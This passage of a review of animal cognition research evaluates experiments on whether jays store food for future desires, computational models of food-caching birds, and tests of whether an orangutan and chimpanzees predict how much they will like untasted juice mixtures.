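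The jays' present appetite alone would not explain a shift of this sort. But the shift would be weaker evidence than a reversal, because a bird that stores equal numbers of peanuts and kibble has not favoured the food it will want later. The bird might only have become less keen on storing kibble after finding it unappealing at recovery, without forming any expectation about peanuts.

### Eurasian jays with two boxes

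Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, offered a new experiment to answer criticisms of the earlier work. According to a press report, *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011), Cheke was particularly concerned that the scrub-jays might just have learned a simple rule about which foods stored well. If peanuts were good when recovered and kibble was disappointing, a bird could start storing peanuts without connecting the choice to its own appetite.

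Cheke and Clayton therefore gave four adult Eurasian jays two boxes of different colours in which to hide raisins and peanuts, in a test that took four days. The birds would get one box back when they were full of one food and the other box when they were full of the other. Each food was therefore right for one box and wrong for the other. For a jay that is full of peanuts when it stores, the possible explanations predict different choices:

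| What determines the jay's choice | Box it gets back when full of peanuts | Box it gets back when full of raisins |
|---|---|---|
| Its appetite while storing | raisins | raisins |
| A rule that peanuts store well | peanuts | peanuts |
| Its appetite at recovery | raisins | peanuts |

Only the last row requires different foods in the two boxes. The second box is harder for the jay, which has to store peanuts just after eating its fill of them. Cheke and Clayton report that the jays distinguished between the two future desires and stored appropriately for each, even though their present desire conflicted with one of them.

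This answers the worry about foods that store well. It also partly answers Suddendorf and Corballis, because a general loss of interest in one food could not produce opposite preferences in the two boxes. The jays could still have learned from their first recovery which food was welcome in which box. Amodio and colleagues apply this explanation to both this experiment and the scrub-jays. Cheke said of the birds that "we don't know what they know, we only know what they're doing".

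Four birds is also a very small sample. If each bird counts once and has an even chance of going in the predicted direction, all four will do so by chance in one experiment out of 16, or 6 per cent. Repeated trials give more data, but they don't show how common the ability is among Eurasian jays. A related finding, that Eurasian jays take account of what another bird wants, gives further reason for caution, because *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* found little support for it in experiments with 14 jays.

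### Monkeys and rats that would become thirsty

In the jay experiments, the experimenters changed the birds' appetites by feeding them. Other researchers have tested whether an animal will account for a change caused by its own choice. Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) let squirrel monkeys and rats choose between a small and a large helping of food that would make them thirsty. They then withheld water for a while, and returned it sooner if the animal had taken the small helping. The animals were not thirsty when they chose, so their appetite at the time favoured the large helping.

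The squirrel monkeys came to take less food, while the rats did not. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) reports that rhesus macaques also seem to have failed a test of this kind. If the squirrel monkeys foresaw their thirst, they let a need they did not yet feel override their appetite, which is close to what the full shopper does.

However, the monkeys learned to choose the small helping over many repetitions. Raby and colleagues, whose scrub-jay experiment came out the following year, objected that the monkeys had received extensive reinforcement for the choice. Their thirst ended sooner each time they took the small helping, so they could have learned to take it without foreseeing anything.

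The failures are no easier to interpret. To pass, an animal must connect its choice with something that happens much later, and Thom and Clayton note that rats typically will not tolerate delays of more than a few seconds when they choose between rewards. A rat that can predict its thirst might therefore still take the large helping, because it gives little weight to anything so far off or because it never learns that its choice affects the water. The results also don't match how closely each species is related to humans, since macaques are closer to us than squirrel monkeys are. That makes it more likely that differences in procedure explain part of the pattern.

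### A room without breakfast

Raby and colleagues (2007) avoided repeated reinforcement by letting their scrub-jays store food only once. Each bird lived in a cage with a compartment at either end. On six consecutive mornings the experimenters shut it in one compartment or the other. In one it found food as soon as it woke, and in the other it had to wait two hours. The food was powdered, so the bird could not hide any of it. On the sixth evening the experimenters gave it whole pine nuts and, for the first time, let it store them in both compartments.

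Pendleton and Clayton report that the eight jays stored an average of about 16.3 nuts in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. Their statistical test (t = 3.01, p = 0.02) implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 19 nuts for the difference. It is therefore fairly clear that the jays stored more in the compartment without breakfast, but uncertain how many more.

In a second experiment, the jays ate peanuts for breakfast at one end of the cage and kibble at the other. When they could store both foods one evening, they put more of each at the end where it had been missing. In *Science News*, Susan Milius quoted Suddendorf, who had criticized earlier experiments with other animals, as saying that the study was the first test of animal planning "to make a strong case".

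The jays had no chance to learn from recovering their stores, because they had never stored anything in these compartments before. In this respect the breakfast experiment is stronger than the satiety experiments, whose evidence comes from the second trial onwards. However, it is weaker evidence that the birds predict their own wants. *Episodic memory in animals?* quotes Raby and colleagues as expecting the jays' storing to reflect "an ability to anticipate future need states", but the difference between the two compartments was the supply of food.

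A jay wakes up hungry whichever end of the cage it is in. To store its nuts in the right place, it needs to know only that one end will have food in the morning and the other will not. It could do this even if it assumed that it would want tomorrow exactly what it wants tonight. The birds had eaten as many nuts as they liked that evening, but the fact that they still stored some doesn't show that they foresaw their hunger, because scrub-jays store food anyway, and even stones. Only their choice of where to store the nuts needs explaining.

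The second experiment comes a little closer to testing whether jays predict their own desires. A jay that stores kibble at the end where it expects peanuts for breakfast might foresee that it will soon tire of peanuts and want kibble. If so, it is predicting its own specific satiety. But it would store food the same way if it liked to have both foods in both places, or if it tended to spread each food evenly. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change what the bird will want in the morning while keeping the supply of food the same.

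### Later tests with jays

*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the scrub-jay result did not replicate when Martin and colleagues tried the breakfast procedure with six Canada jays, a northern species that also stores food. The Canada jays stored more where food had usually been available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays did. A study of six birds might easily miss a modest effect, but the small sample less convincingly explains a preference in the opposite direction. The two species may differ, or the Canada jays may have been drawn to the place they associated with food.

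Amodio and colleagues, working in Clayton's own laboratory, designed a harder version for nine Eurasian jays. The cage had three compartments, and each bird visited one a day for nine days in a fixed order. The food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. With compartments A, B and C, the schedule was:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
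| Compartment | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Food | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |

If the pattern continued, the jay would get macadamias in compartment A on day 10. A jay that had kept track of both cycles should store peanuts in A. A jay that was only evening out past supplies should store macadamias there, because it had received peanuts in A twice and macadamias only once.

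Before the experiment, Amodio and colleagues tested whether eating a food changed what the birds wanted. They gave each jay 50 grams of one powdered food for 15 minutes, then offered it 50 whole peanuts and 50 macadamia halves. A bird took part only if it showed a relative preference for the food it had not just eaten.

In the main test, the jays could store both foods in all three compartments. Their choices matched neither explanation's predictions and were best explained by the birds spreading their stores evenly. A second experiment with eight of the birds, in which the compartments had either contained food or been empty, had the same outcome. These results don't support planning, but they don't rule it out either. A bird had to follow two overlapping cycles after seeing each combination of compartment and food only once or twice, so it could fail the task and still know what it will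 want to eat in the morning.

Thom and Clayton asked whether scrub-jays take account of when they will get their food back. In their first experiment, eight jays could hide 40 mealworms in three trays, which they got back after 1, 25 and 49 hours. One bird refused to store mealworms and had 30 wax moth larvae instead. Mealworms go bad quickly, and most animals prefer to get rewards sooner, so Thom and Clayton expected the birds to favour the 1-hour tray. Over the last three of eight trials, the birds stored about as many worms in the 49-hour tray as in the 1-hour tray (p = 0.904).

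A second experiment used a single tray and 20 wax moth larvae. The jays stored an average of 5.24 larvae when the tray came back after seven minutes and 4.97 when it came back after 26 hours, and the difference was not significant. They may not have learned which delay to expect, or the drive to store may be insensitive to delay. Either possibility matters for the satiety experiments, where a jay that predicts its wants has to connect the food it is hiding with its own state when it recovers that food. Scrub-jays can learn something about the conditions at recovery, since they avoid places where other birds have raided their stores and stop hiding a food that has always gone bad before they recover it. But they learn this over several trials, from what they find when they return.

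None of these later studies repeated the procedure in which a bird is full of one food when it stores and full of another when it recovers what it stored. The evidence that jays act on a future desire, rather than a future shortage, therefore still comes mainly from Correia and colleagues' scrub-jays and Cheke and Clayton's four Eurasian jays. In both experiments, the birds had recovered food at least once before they began to store what they would later want.

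## Whether simple learning explains the jays' behaviour

A jay that finds a peanut it hid yesterday may remember hiding it. According to the mnemonic association hypothesis, a good find strengthens the remembered act of storing, and the jay repeats that act at the next opportunity. The jay learns when it recovers the food, by connecting the reward with its memory of what it did a day or more earlier, so it doesn't have to look ahead when it stores.

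Amodio and colleagues point out that mnemonic association, like planning, requires the jay to remember what it stored, where and when. A planning jay uses these memories when it stores food, to work out what it will need, while a jay that learns by mnemonic association uses them when it recovers food, to work out which of its past actions had good results.

Mnemonic association can explain the two satiety experiments and why scrub-jays stop hiding a food that has always gone bad. It cannot explain the breakfast experiments, in which the birds had no chance to learn from recovering food they had hidden.

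The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a different explanation for the breakfast results, the compensatory caching hypothesis. On this view, jays tend to store each food where they have seldom found it. Spreading each food widely would protect a bird against thieves that raid only one kind of food. Field observations offer some support. Observers never saw American crows hide walnuts near the trees that bore them, and the crows first carried the nuts up to 2 kilometres away.

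Amodio and colleagues propose that the bird keeps a weight for each food in each place. Suppose it has found no peanuts in any of the three places it knows, A, B and C. Its three weights for peanuts are equal, so it spreads its peanuts evenly. If it then finds peanuts in A, the weight for A falls, and it puts more of its peanuts in B and C. A jay like this would store nuts in the room without breakfast, and would put kibble where it had been given peanuts. But these weights do not depend on appetite, so they do not explain why a bird full of peanuts would start storing peanuts.

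Together, the two hypotheses explained every result published by 2021. Planning explains the same results with one hypothesis instead of two, but this is only a weak point in its favour, because a bird could easily have both an inborn tendency to spread its food and an ability to learn from what it recovers.

### Planning against compensation

In the three-compartment experiment by Amodio and colleagues, the food a jay had found most often in each compartment was not the food due there next, so planning and compensation predicted opposite choices. The table gives the predictions for a bird that started with peanuts in compartment A.

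| Compartment | Food found on days 1 to 9 | Food due next | A planner stores more | A compensator stores more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peanuts twice, macadamias once | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |
| B | macadamias twice, peanuts once | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |
| C | peanuts twice, macadamias once | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |

A planner that thought only about the next day would store peanuts in A and ignore the other two compartments.

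Only six of the nine jays reached the final test in each of the study's two experiments. In the first, one of the six stored nothing and another stored a single nut. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of where the nuts went. In the best model, which had a probability of 0.997, each bird had its own favourite food and no preference between compartments. The best version of the planning hypothesis had a probability of 0.0014, and the compensation hypothesis 0.00001. Planning was more probable than compensation only because of one bird, Lisbon, which stored seven nuts exactly as the planning hypothesis predicts. Without Lisbon's data, compensation was more probable than planning, though both remained very improbable.

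The second experiment, in which a compartment held either food or an empty bowl, was meant to be easier. The probability of an even spread was 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensation and 0.002 for planning. If Lisbon was planning, it should have put most of its nuts in the one compartment where it could expect an empty bowl within the next three days. It put only one of its eight nuts there, so its success in the first experiment was probably luck.

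These results are stronger evidence against planning than against compensation, which was only four or five times less probable than an even spread in the second experiment. But each bird was tested only once, so the study could have missed a modest effect of either kind. The jays also spent only 15 minutes in a compartment each day, whereas the scrub-jays in the breakfast experiment had two hours. Because the birds never recovered what they had stored, the study did not test mnemonic association.

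### Simulated jays

Another way to test the simple explanations is to build a bird that has nothing else. Brea and Gerstner (2019), in *A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds*, described a program that learns much as mnemonic association proposes, and fitted it to 22 experiments. With Clayton, they extended the work to 28 experiments in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023). Their main program, the Plastic Caching Model, has three parts:

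1. Hunger. The bird has a separate hunger level, from 0 to 1, for each food. The level falls while the bird digests that food and rises again afterwards.
2. Memory. Seeing a tray brings back which food the bird hid there. The memory passes through seven layers of simulated neurons as it ages, and the layer that responds indicates how long ago the bird hid the food.
3. Storing weights. For each food, the bird has one weight for a tray's position and another for its appearance. These weights change with experience.

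When the bird considers storing a food in a tray, it calculates

preference = *w*(position) + *w*(appearance) + *v* × hunger + bias

where *v* sets how strongly hunger for that food affects storing, and the bias is a constant. The program keeps the result between 0 and 1. The higher the preference for an action, the more often the bird chooses it.

The weights change when the bird looks for food it remembers hiding. If the food has gone or rotted, each weight *w* falls by α × *w*, where α is a learning rate. If the food is fresh, each weight rises by α × *e* × (1 − *w*), where *e* is how much the bird wants to eat that food at that moment.

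### From an empty tray to the next choice

In one of the 28 experiments, for example, Selvino de Kort and colleagues let scrub-jays hide worms in tray A while a transparent cover kept them out of tray B. A day later, the birds could search both trays. For four of the jays, the experimenters had moved the worms from A to B. After two rounds, the birds could store worms in either tray, and these four stored mostly in B. Four others, whose worms had not been moved, still preferred A.

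Suppose, with invented numbers, that both weights for worms start at 0.3 in each tray, hunger adds 0.2 and the bias is zero. The preference for each tray is then 0.8, so the bird picks A half the time. The next day it remembers hiding worms in A, looks there three times and finds nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, each failure reduces both weights for A by a fifth, from 0.3 to 0.24, then to 0.19 and 0.15. The preference for A is now about 0.51, and the bird would pick it 39 per cent of the time. Three more failures in the second round reduce that to 31 per cent, ignoring any effect of finding worms in B.

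In the simulated brain, remembering the worms reactivates the connections that the bird used to store them, so a disappointment can alter those connections a day later. By the time the bird chooses where to store again, the connections have already changed, so it doesn't need to imagine returning to an empty tray or keep a record of why they changed.

The same equations can make a bird store a food it doesn't currently want. Suppose a jay is full of peanuts when it stores food and full of kibble when it recovers it. If all its weights start at 0.3 and hunger adds 0.2 for kibble but nothing for peanuts, its preference for storing is 0.6 for peanuts and 0.8 for kibble. It therefore stores more kibble, as the real scrub-jays did on trial 1. At recovery, its desire to eat is 0.9 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble. Finding one of each raises its peanut weights to 0.43 and its kibble weights to 0.31.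 The next time it stores, again full of peanuts, its preference is 0.85 for peanuts and 0.83 for kibble, so it has begun to favour the food it will want later.

Since each tray has its own weights, the bird could also learn opposite preferences for two boxes, as Cheke and Clayton's Eurasian jays did.

To explain the breakfast experiments, the model needs another rule. When a simulated bird is very hungry for a food, its weights for storing that food slowly rise in whichever storing places it can see. If the time constant, which sets how fast the weight grows, is 300 minutes, two hungry hours in a room without breakfast would raise a weight from 0.3 to about 0.53. In a room with peanuts for breakfast, the bird soon stops being hungry for peanuts but may stay hungry for kibble and so become more inclined to store kibble there.

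The 2023 version is a form of compensatory caching that depends on the bird's hunger rather than on the food supply alone. In the 2019 version, the bird became less inclined to store a food wherever that food was plentiful. If the 2023 version is right, the real scrub-jays may have stored nuts in one room because they had repeatedly been hungry there. They would then have been responding to past hunger, without any expectation about the next morning.

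### Having hunger and predicting it

The simulated bird's hunger affects its behaviour in three ways: through its present appetite, how much it values the food it recovers, and the places where it has been hungry. None of these requires it to predict its hunger. Its peanut weights carry some information about what it will want, because they rise most when it recovers peanuts while hungry for them. But they also depend on whether the peanuts were stolen or rotten, and the bird cannot separate these influences. If an experimenter changed the meal before recovery from kibble to peanuts, the bird would keep storing peanuts until it had recovered some while full of them.

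That puts the Plastic Caching Model at level two. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner compared it with a second program, the Planning-By-Replay Model, which comes much closer to level three. It has the same hunger and memory, but chooses what to store differently:

1. Whenever the bird encounters a tray, it records which tray it was, how hungry it was for each food, and what it found.
2. Before storing, it compares its last three records with earlier ones and finds the occasions when it saw the same trays in the same order.
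3. It reads forward from those points, through up to six later records, to find when it next encountered the tray it is considering.
4. It favours storing the foods it was hungry for on those occasions. Records of missing or rotten food count against storing, and records further ahead count for less.

The stored hunger levels work as a forecast. If the bird was hungry for peanuts the last time events unfolded this way, it acts as though it will be hungry for them again. This meets the definition of a preference self-model, but in a very limited form, because the bird can look up its past hunger but cannot calculate how an unfamiliar meal would change it. The woman who shops after a large lunch, by contrast, can expect to be hungry after skipping a meal she has never skipped before.

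### How well the simulations fit

To compare the programs with real birds, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner took 1,568 figures, such as averages and significance test results, from the published reports of the 28 experiments. They tuned each program to these figures and simulated every experiment with the original number of birds, which ranged from 4 to 24. For each experiment they chose one to three statistical tests that supported its main finding. A simulation succeeded if all of these tests came out on the same side of the 5 per cent significance threshold as in the real experiment.

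On average, the Plastic Caching Model succeeded in 48 to 55 per cent of simulations. When the simulations included ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of the most significant tests. The researchers consider this close to the best possible result because they assume that about 10 per cent of the published findings are false positives. The planning model did no better than the Plastic Caching Model.

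The model succeeded in only half of the simulations, in large part because the experiments used so few birds. Even if it described jays perfectly, repeating the real studies at the same size would produce the published pattern of results only about half the time. Brea and colleagues suggest that this is why the breakfast result did not appear in six Canada jays. For the same reason, an isolated success with four or eight birds deserves caution, whichever explanation it favours.

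They also removed parts of the program to see which ones it needed. With fixed storing weights, the program did worse only on the 11 experiments that tested adaptation to future needs. Removing the memory as well worsened its results on 11 memory experiments, and removing hunger worsened them on five experiments about specific satiety. So the changing weights account for the behaviour that looks like planning, at least in the simulated birds.

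### How much a sufficient explanation proves

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner conclude that learning without mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future, can explain all 28 experiments. If they are right, the jays' behaviour doesn't prove that they foresaw their wants, because simpler learning could have produced it. This doesn't show that jays actually learn this way, since the planning model fits the results about as well.

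The fit is also a weaker test of the program than the number of experiments suggests. The researchers tuned the program separately for almost every experiment, and some experiments supplied very little data, with just five figures from one of the breakfast studies. When the researchers used a single set of values for all the experiments, the models could not capture how much the results varied between them. That variation may reflect the season or other unmeasured influences. The researchers also knew the results when they designed the program. Its rule about hungry places, for example, deals with exactly the experiments that learning at recovery cannot explain.

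None of this favours planning, because the planning model had the same advantages and gained nothing from its record of past hunger. But it is only one possible model of planning, as its authors acknowledge, and another might fit better. They propose a way neurons could carry out the simple learning, but have found no comparably simple one for the planning model's replay. This makes the simple model easier to test in the brain, but it is weak evidence about which mechanism jays use, because so little is known about how their brains store such memories.

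Clayton has worked on both sides of this question. A year after the simulations appeared, Davies and Clayton still described the satiety results as "clear evidence" against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, while noting that critics did not accept them as evidence of true foresight. Both positions are defensible, because the hypothesis can mean two things. The jays' behaviour refutes it if it means that animals never act against a present appetite in favour of a later one. But if it means that animals cannot represent a future need, the behaviour does not refute it, because a simulated bird with no foresight behaves the same way. The second meaning is the relevant one for preference self-models, and the jay experiments so far give little reason to prefer level three to level two.

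### Experiments that could separate the models

The two programs can help experimenters design tests even if neither is right. Experimenters can first run a new procedure on simulated birds, check that the programs behave differently, and estimate how many real birds they would need to detect the difference. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner propose such an experiment, and expect a moderate number of jays to be enough to distinguish simple learning from replay.

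Judging by their equations, the two models should predict different behaviour when the events before storing vary. The simple model has one set of weights for each tray, whatever happened beforehand, whereas the replay model takes account of the order of events. Suppose that a jay always stores in the same white tray, but sees a red tray beforehand on some days and a blue one on others. After seeing the red tray, it has eaten its fill of peanuts by the time the white tray comes back, and after seeing the blue one, it has eaten its fill of raisins. Under the simple model, which averages over the two kinds of day, the jay would store the same mixture each time. Under the replay model, it would store raisins on red days and peanuts on blue ones.

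If a jay passed this test, the Plastic Caching Model as it stands could not explain the result, but some other form of simple learning might. A program with extra weights for the colour of the earlier tray could learn the right choices from enough recoveries.

Memory research has a similar problem. In *Remembering the "when"*, Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2026) count at least 288 ways a brain could remember what happened, where and how long ago. They propose three kinds of experiment to narrow these down. In one, an animal learns how to respond when it remembers seeing a red triangle a certain time ago, and the experimenter then tests it with a blue square after various delays. How far the animal extends the rule depends on how its brain combines what it saw with how long ago it saw it. But some of the possible mechanisms send the same signal to the part of the brain that chooses the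 action, so no purely behavioural experiment can tell them apart. These tests would also not show whether the animal plans.

Simple learning would be a less plausible explanation if a jay could combine things it had learned separately. An experimenter could first teach it, with no storing trays in the cage, that a red light in the evening means a large meal of peanuts the next day. On other days, the jay would learn that the white tray always comes back just after that meal, without yet having stored anything in it. Then one evening the red light would come on, and the jay would have peanuts, raisins and the white tray for the first time. Neither program could connect the light with what to store, because both learn about storing only when a tray is present. If the jay chose raisins while it was still hungry for peanuts, and a matched group that had learned to expect raisins chose peanuts,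 the birds would probably be predicting how a meal changes what they want. The experimenter would also have to rule out a tendency to store whichever food the light did not signal, for instance by serving the meal after the tray came back instead of before.

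## Predicting whether an untasted drink will be pleasant

When a jay recovers a peanut, the reward can teach it what to store next time, but an animal offered a drink it has never tasted has no such reward to learn from. Psychologists call predicting how much one will like something not yet experienced affective forecasting. People who have never had lemonade can guess that lemon juice will taste better with sugar, and can tell without trying one that a liver-flavoured ice lolly would be revolting. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued in 2007 that only humans can make such predictions, and that other animals have to find out by trial and error.

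A mixture of two familiar drinks is a convenient test. The animal can base a prediction on the ingredients, but it cannot remember being rewarded with the mixture. It may still remember being rewarded with the ingredients, and the main question about these experiments is how much of the results that memory explains.

The test covers only the part of level three that concerns new things. The animal drinks as soon as it has chosen, so it doesn't have to foresee any change in its hunger or thirst.

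### An orangutan and four juices

In *Affective forecasting in an orangutan* (2016), Sauciuc, Persson and colleagues tested Naong, a 21-year-old male at a Swedish zoo, and ten people for comparison. Naong first became familiar with cherry juice, rhubarb juice, lemon juice and diluted cider vinegar, each a different colour. He liked cherry best and lemon least.

Four drinks make six mixtures of two, and pairing each mixture with each single drink gives 24 comparisons. Naong faced each comparison four times, for a total of 96 trials. On each trial, the experimenter set out three bottles, poured one into another, and let Naong choose between the mixture and the remaining drink. In the second half of the trials, the experimenter covered the bottles before pouring, so Naong knew which drinks were in the mixture but could not see its colour.

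In 21 of the 24 comparisons, Naong made the same choice the first two times. The people did so in 17 to 22. These figures measure only consistency, although Scientific American's *Orangutan Picks Cocktail by Seeing Ingredients* presented 21 as the number of choices that matched the researchers' predictions. An ape that always took the mixture, which was twice as large as the single drink, would have scored 24, but over the first two encounters Naong took the mixture 27 times and the single drink 21 times. He still preferred the sweet drinks after the experimenters swapped the colours of the sweet and sour ones, so he wasn't just choosing by colour.

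To find out which drinks Naong liked, Sauciuc and colleagues later offered him all ten in pairs, with the mixtures already blended and dyed in new colours. He sampled both drinks before choosing between them. They compared this ranking with the one from his first two encounters with each comparison, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Naong's correlation was 0.67, and the people's ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, although the people had ranked the drinks by reporting their preferences. Naong's earlier choices therefore tended to favour the drinks he later preferred when he could no longer tell what was in them.

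### What averaging predicts

Four years later, Sauciuc and Persson (2020), in *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations*, introduced a way to state in advance what each ape should choose. They ranked the single drinks from 1 (least liked) to 4 (most liked) and gave each mixture the average of its ingredients' ranks:

value of mixture = (value of ingredient 1 + value of ingredient 2) / 2

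They did not claim that the apes do this sum. To see what it predicts, suppose cherry is worth 10 to an ape, rhubarb 8, vinegar 3 and lemon 1. These numbers are invented, but they follow Naong's order of preference.

| Mixture | Average value | Better than | Worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry and rhubarb | 9 | rhubarb, vinegar, lemon | cherry |
| cherry and vinegar | 6.5 | vinegar, lemon | cherry, rhubarb |
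| cherry and lemon | 5.5 | vinegar, lemon | cherry, rhubarb |
| rhubarb and vinegar | 5.5 | vinegar, lemon | cherry, rhubarb |
| rhubarb and lemon | 4.5 | vinegar, lemon | cherry, rhubarb |
| vinegar and lemon | 2 | lemon | cherry, rhubarb, vinegar |

Naong chose rhubarb over the cherry-lemon and cherry-vinegar mixes, but not over the cherry-rhubarb mix. Sauciuc and Persson applied averaged ranks to his first two encounters with each comparison, and these matched 45 of his 48 choices.

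A high score is weaker evidence of averaging than it seems, because an ape can get most of the comparisons right without it. If a mixture always tastes better than its worse ingredient and worse than its better one, the ape can get 20 of the 24 comparisons right by knowing how it ranks the four drinks, without knowing how much more it likes one than another. For example, a mixture of cherry and rhubarb must taste better than vinegar, because both ingredients do.

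That leaves four comparisons, and averaged ranks give a tie in two of them. The other two compare the mixture of cherry and lemon with rhubarb and with vinegar. An ape that always went for its favourite ingredient would take the mixture both times, and one that always avoided its least favourite would refuse it both times. An ape that averaged the ranks would choose rhubarb over the mixture, but the mixture over vinegar. Naong did this on all four trials, two for each comparison. An ape choosing at random would do so one time in 16.

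### Two chimpanzees with different results

Sauciuc and Persson began with five chimpanzees at the same zoo. Three failed the preliminary stage, which required a stable ranking of four juices, even though one had up to 746 trials. The two that went on were a male, Tjobbe, and a female, Maria Magdalena, who took the test twice with different juices. Tjobbe ranked his juices in the order pomegranate, pineapple, golden grapefruit and lemon. Each chimpanzee made the 24 comparisons twice, and this time the mixture and the single drink were the same size.

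The table shows how often the choices matched the averages, first over all 48 trials and then over the trials where averaging predicts a different choice from the simpler rules about a favourite or least favourite ingredient.

| Participant | All trials | Trials that separate averaging from simpler rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tjobbe | 88% | 4 of 4 |
| Maria Magdalena | 85% and 79% | 4 of 8 |
| Naong | 94% | 4 of 4 |
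| Ten people | 77% to 94% | 25 of 40 |

Maria Magdalena's overall scores are well above chance, but her 4 out of 8 is what guessing would produce on average. She would also have scored 4 by always pursuing her favourite juice or always avoiding her least favourite, so her choices are no evidence that she weighed both ingredients. Tjobbe's choices are some evidence that he did, but they come from only four trials.

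Four of the people also scored 50 per cent on these trials, and one did worse. Since people can imagine how a mixture will taste, a low score doesn't show that a participant cannot. The use of ranks may explain the low scores, because ranks leave out how strongly someone likes or dislikes each drink. If lemon is worth −10 to someone and cherry 10, the mixture is worth 0, and that person should choose vinegar worth 3 over it. Averaging the values would predict this choice, but averaging the ranks would not.

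Both ape studies also include choices of mixtures the ape had already tasted. Each mixture appears in four comparisons, so after choosing a mixture once, an ape could have relied on its memory of the taste in later comparisons. Rats can learn what a drink is worth by tasting it, so memory is a serious alternative explanation for the later trials. Sauciuc and Persson reply that the chimpanzees did about as well in their first 24 trials as in their second 24, and that their mismatches did not cluster near the start. They add that a person who deliberately sampled the mixtures in a pilot test had learned them only after 48 trials. These points make it unlikely that learning explains the whole result. A cleaner analysis would count only an ape's choices up to and including the first time it took each mixture.

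The chimpanzees did not take a later tasting test like Naong's. Their choices agreed with an average of how much they liked each ingredient separately, but Sauciuc and Persson did not measure how much the chimpanzees liked the mixtures.

### Is averaging a preference self-model?

An ape that averages its liking for the ingredients has an estimate of how much it will like a new drink, and it uses the estimate to choose. This seems to fit the definition of a preference self-model, but a very simple learning program could do the same. The program could store one number for each juice, such as 10 for cherry and 1 for lemon, and value a drink by multiplying each number by that juice's share and adding the results. A half-and-half mixture would get 5.5. The program generalises from familiar cues to a new combination, but no part of it is dedicated to predicting what it will like. If it counts as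 having a preference self-model, then almost any system that learns values and can apply them to new cases has one, and the term no longer distinguishes anything of interest.

An ape could also choose by predicting the flavour. It might combine its memories of cherry and lemon into something sweet with a sour edge, and then react to that imagined flavour. This would be a stronger form of level three, because the ape would be using that reaction to predict how it would respond to the real drink. For most of the mixtures in these studies, both methods lead to the same choice.

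Sauciuc and Persson argue against generalisation because it would make the apes prefer the single drinks, which are closest to what they already know. The chimpanzees showed no such preference. But an animal that generalises need not favour what is familiar. Having learned that vinegar is unpleasant, it could value a mixture of two juices it likes above vinegar from the start. The covered bottles in Naong's experiment rule out generalisation from the colour of the mixture, but not from the ingredients he had just seen and could remember.

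Sauciuc and Persson also draw on research on people. Brain imaging shows that when people judge the value of food combinations they have never tasted, they use some of the same regions as when they imagine events. Patients whose memory for personal events is damaged are also worse at judging how pleasant a flavour combination is. Chimpanzees have similar brain networks, so it is reasonable to suspect they use a similar process. Sauciuc and Persson acknowledge that similar behaviour can have different causes, and describe the apes' ability as resembling affective forecasting rather than being the human form of it.

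Monkeys can also value options they have never encountered. Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues, in *Activation and disruption of a neural mechanism for novel choice in monkeys*, found that macaques inferred the values of new options from their similarity to parts of earlier ones. The monkeys' estimates changed when the researchers used ultrasound to disrupt the medial frontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, but not when they disrupted neighbouring tissue. So apes are not the only animals that can work out a new option's value from familiar parts, and this ability depends on a particular brain region. But the finding does not show whether a monkey forecasts its own enjoyment or only assigns a value to the option.

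### Mixtures that averaging gets wrong

The best way to separate these explanations is to use mixtures that taste very different from the average of their ingredients, such as a liver-flavoured ice lolly. Somebody who likes both liver and ice lollies would expect to enjoy it if they averaged the two, but most people expect to hate it. Two unpleasant drinks that taste good together would be equally useful.

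The published rankings of the ten people who took Naong's test show that a mixture of even ordinary juices can be more or less pleasant than the average of its ingredients. Two people liked lemon mixed with rhubarb best of all ten drinks, so they preferred it to either juice alone. Three others ranked a mixture containing vinegar below pure vinegar. Nobody ranked the mixture of vinegar and lemon, the two drinks Naong liked least, higher than seventh.

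One of the people who liked lemon and rhubarb best made choices that correlated much more strongly with their later ranking (0.94) than with the averages (0.71), as we would expect from someone who can tell when a mixture will be better than its parts. However, this person had tasted some of the mixtures by the second encounter and may have remembered their choices when ranking the drinks. Naong's choices correlated more strongly with the averages (0.83) than with what he liked when he tasted the drinks in disguise (0.67). This difference may be due to chance, since there were only ten drinks, and six of the ten people also followed the averages more closely than their own taste.

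For a more direct test, suppose an ape dislikes a salty drink, which it values at 2, and a bitter drink, which it values at 1. The salt masks the bitterness, so the ape would value a mixture of the two at 6 once it tasted it. The experimenter offers a choice between the untasted mixture and a bland juice that the ape values at 4 (all these values are invented). An ape that averaged the values of the two ingredients would value the mixture at 1.5 and choose the juice. An ape that correctly predicted the flavour would choose the mixture the first time it was offered.

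Failing this test would mean little unless the ape had already had a chance to learn that salt masks bitterness. The experimenter could first let it taste salt with several other bitter drinks, then test it with a new one. The test should also include two pleasant drinks that spoil each other, again after experience with similar pairs, to detect an ape that has only learned to favour mixtures. An ape that passed both parts would have learned how its liking for a mixture depends on the ingredients, and could use this to predict its response to a new drink. That would be a more substantial preference self-model than an average of its liking for each ingredient.

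No one appears to have run such a test on an animal. In 2020, Sauciuc and Persson knew of only four sets of results that might show affective forecasting in apes, and all four came from Naong and the two chimpanzees.

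## Acting now against a preference one will have later

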